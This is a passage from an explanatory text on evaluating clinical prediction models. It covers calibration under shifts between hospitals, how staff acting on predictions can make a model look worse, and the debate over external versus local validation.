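A good result at another hospital may show only that its patients resemble those the model was trained on. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, using data from patients at six academic hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at each hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, then tested them at the others. The table shows results for models trained at Johns Hopkins on patients who had surgery without follow-up chemotherapy. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

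| Tested in | Alive without recurrence at five years | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 25% | Below 0.10 |
| Yokohama | 24% | Below 0.10 |
| Graz | 62% | Nearly 0.35 |

At Johns Hopkins, the five-year figure was 22%. If the researchers had tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they could have concluded that the models worked everywhere.

Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration was worse when the patients differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. This is partly because the measure of difference includes the outcome, and a model trained where 78% of patients relapse or die will overestimate risk where only 38% do. That 40-point gap could explain nearly all of the error in Graz, and recalibration might remove much of it. The study does not show that the models ranked patients worse in Graz.

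A well-calibrated model can also be of little use. The model trained in Graz was fairly well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, where patients' risk was also relatively low, but it predicted a risk between about 20% and 45% for nearly everyone. Using it to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating every patient.

The same caution applies to splits, so the evaluator should report how much the two groups differed alongside the prediction model's score. The membership model described earlier is one way to measure this difference.

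### When staff act on the predictions

Once staff can see a model's predictions, they may treat high-risk patients sooner and prevent some deaths. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, a problem that Corbin and colleagues describe.

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of death for 100 patients and a 2% risk for another 900. Staff then give the high-risk patients extra care, which halves their death rate.

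| | Before staff see the scores | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | 30 | 15 |
| Deaths among 900 other patients | 18 | 18 |
| Deaths predicted | 48 | 48 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The model has saved 15 lives, but its AUROC has fallen by 0.10 and it now predicts 48 deaths when 33 occur. A monitoring system would probably raise an alarm. If the developer retrained the model on the new data, it would predict a 15% risk for these patients. Staff might then stop giving them extra care, and deaths would rise again.

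Records from before the model's launch cannot show how care prompted by its scores changes patients' outcomes. Neither can a silent trial, because staff do not see the scores. To measure this effect, a hospital can choose at random which patients' scores to show staff. Outcomes for patients whose scores are hidden show how accurate the predictions would be without the extra care, and comparing the two groups shows whether the model helps. Corbin and colleagues built this option into their system. Hiding scores is easiest to justify when doctors do not know whether seeing them benefits patients, and would be much harder to defend for a sepsis warning that doctors already believe in.

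### Should hospitals rely on outside tests or their own?

Youssef (2023), in *All models are local*, argues that hospitals should replace external validation with repeated local validation. Patients and practices differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model that worked elsewhere may not work at a given hospital. Developers can also update models often now, which makes a single test of a fixed version less informative. A shorter version of the argument, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that few researchers study whether a model is useful after launch, so external validation becomes the final test by default.

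Others want more external validation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it important but often neglected. *From bedside to bench* considers it essential for any model used outside the place where it was developed, but accepts that no model is ever fully validated. It also notes that testing a model after launch has its own difficulties. An obvious one is that staff act on the model's predictions, which can change the outcomes used to test it.

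In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) take a position between these two. They argue that a model is only ever valid for a particular population and setting, so researchers should first decide where they will use it and then test it there. Their example is a heart-attack model developed in Manchester. If only that hospital will use it, a careful internal test on a sufficiently large dataset may be enough, and results from other hospitals add little. If a London hospital wants to adopt it, the model needs a new test on London patients. When no suitable data exist, researchers should describe how the patients in the test data differ from those they intend to serve (the "validation gap") and reweight the results where possible. This approach makes the most sense for splits because it ties each test to a planned use.

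Local testing is hardest for small hospitals. Detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 requires data on roughly 200 deaths, as calculated earlier. A community hospital with 50 deaths a year would need four years to collect them, and by then its patients or the model might have changed. It therefore has to rely partly on results from similar hospitals. It can still run a short silent trial, because missing inputs and a broken data feed show up much sooner.

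Guidelines cover some of these issues. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, calls for clear definitions of the population and context. Sperrin and colleagues point out that reviewers using PROBAST, a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, check whether a study's patients and setting match those they are interested in. But a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that researchers have no formal guidance on how to run silent trials, and name and report them inconsistently.
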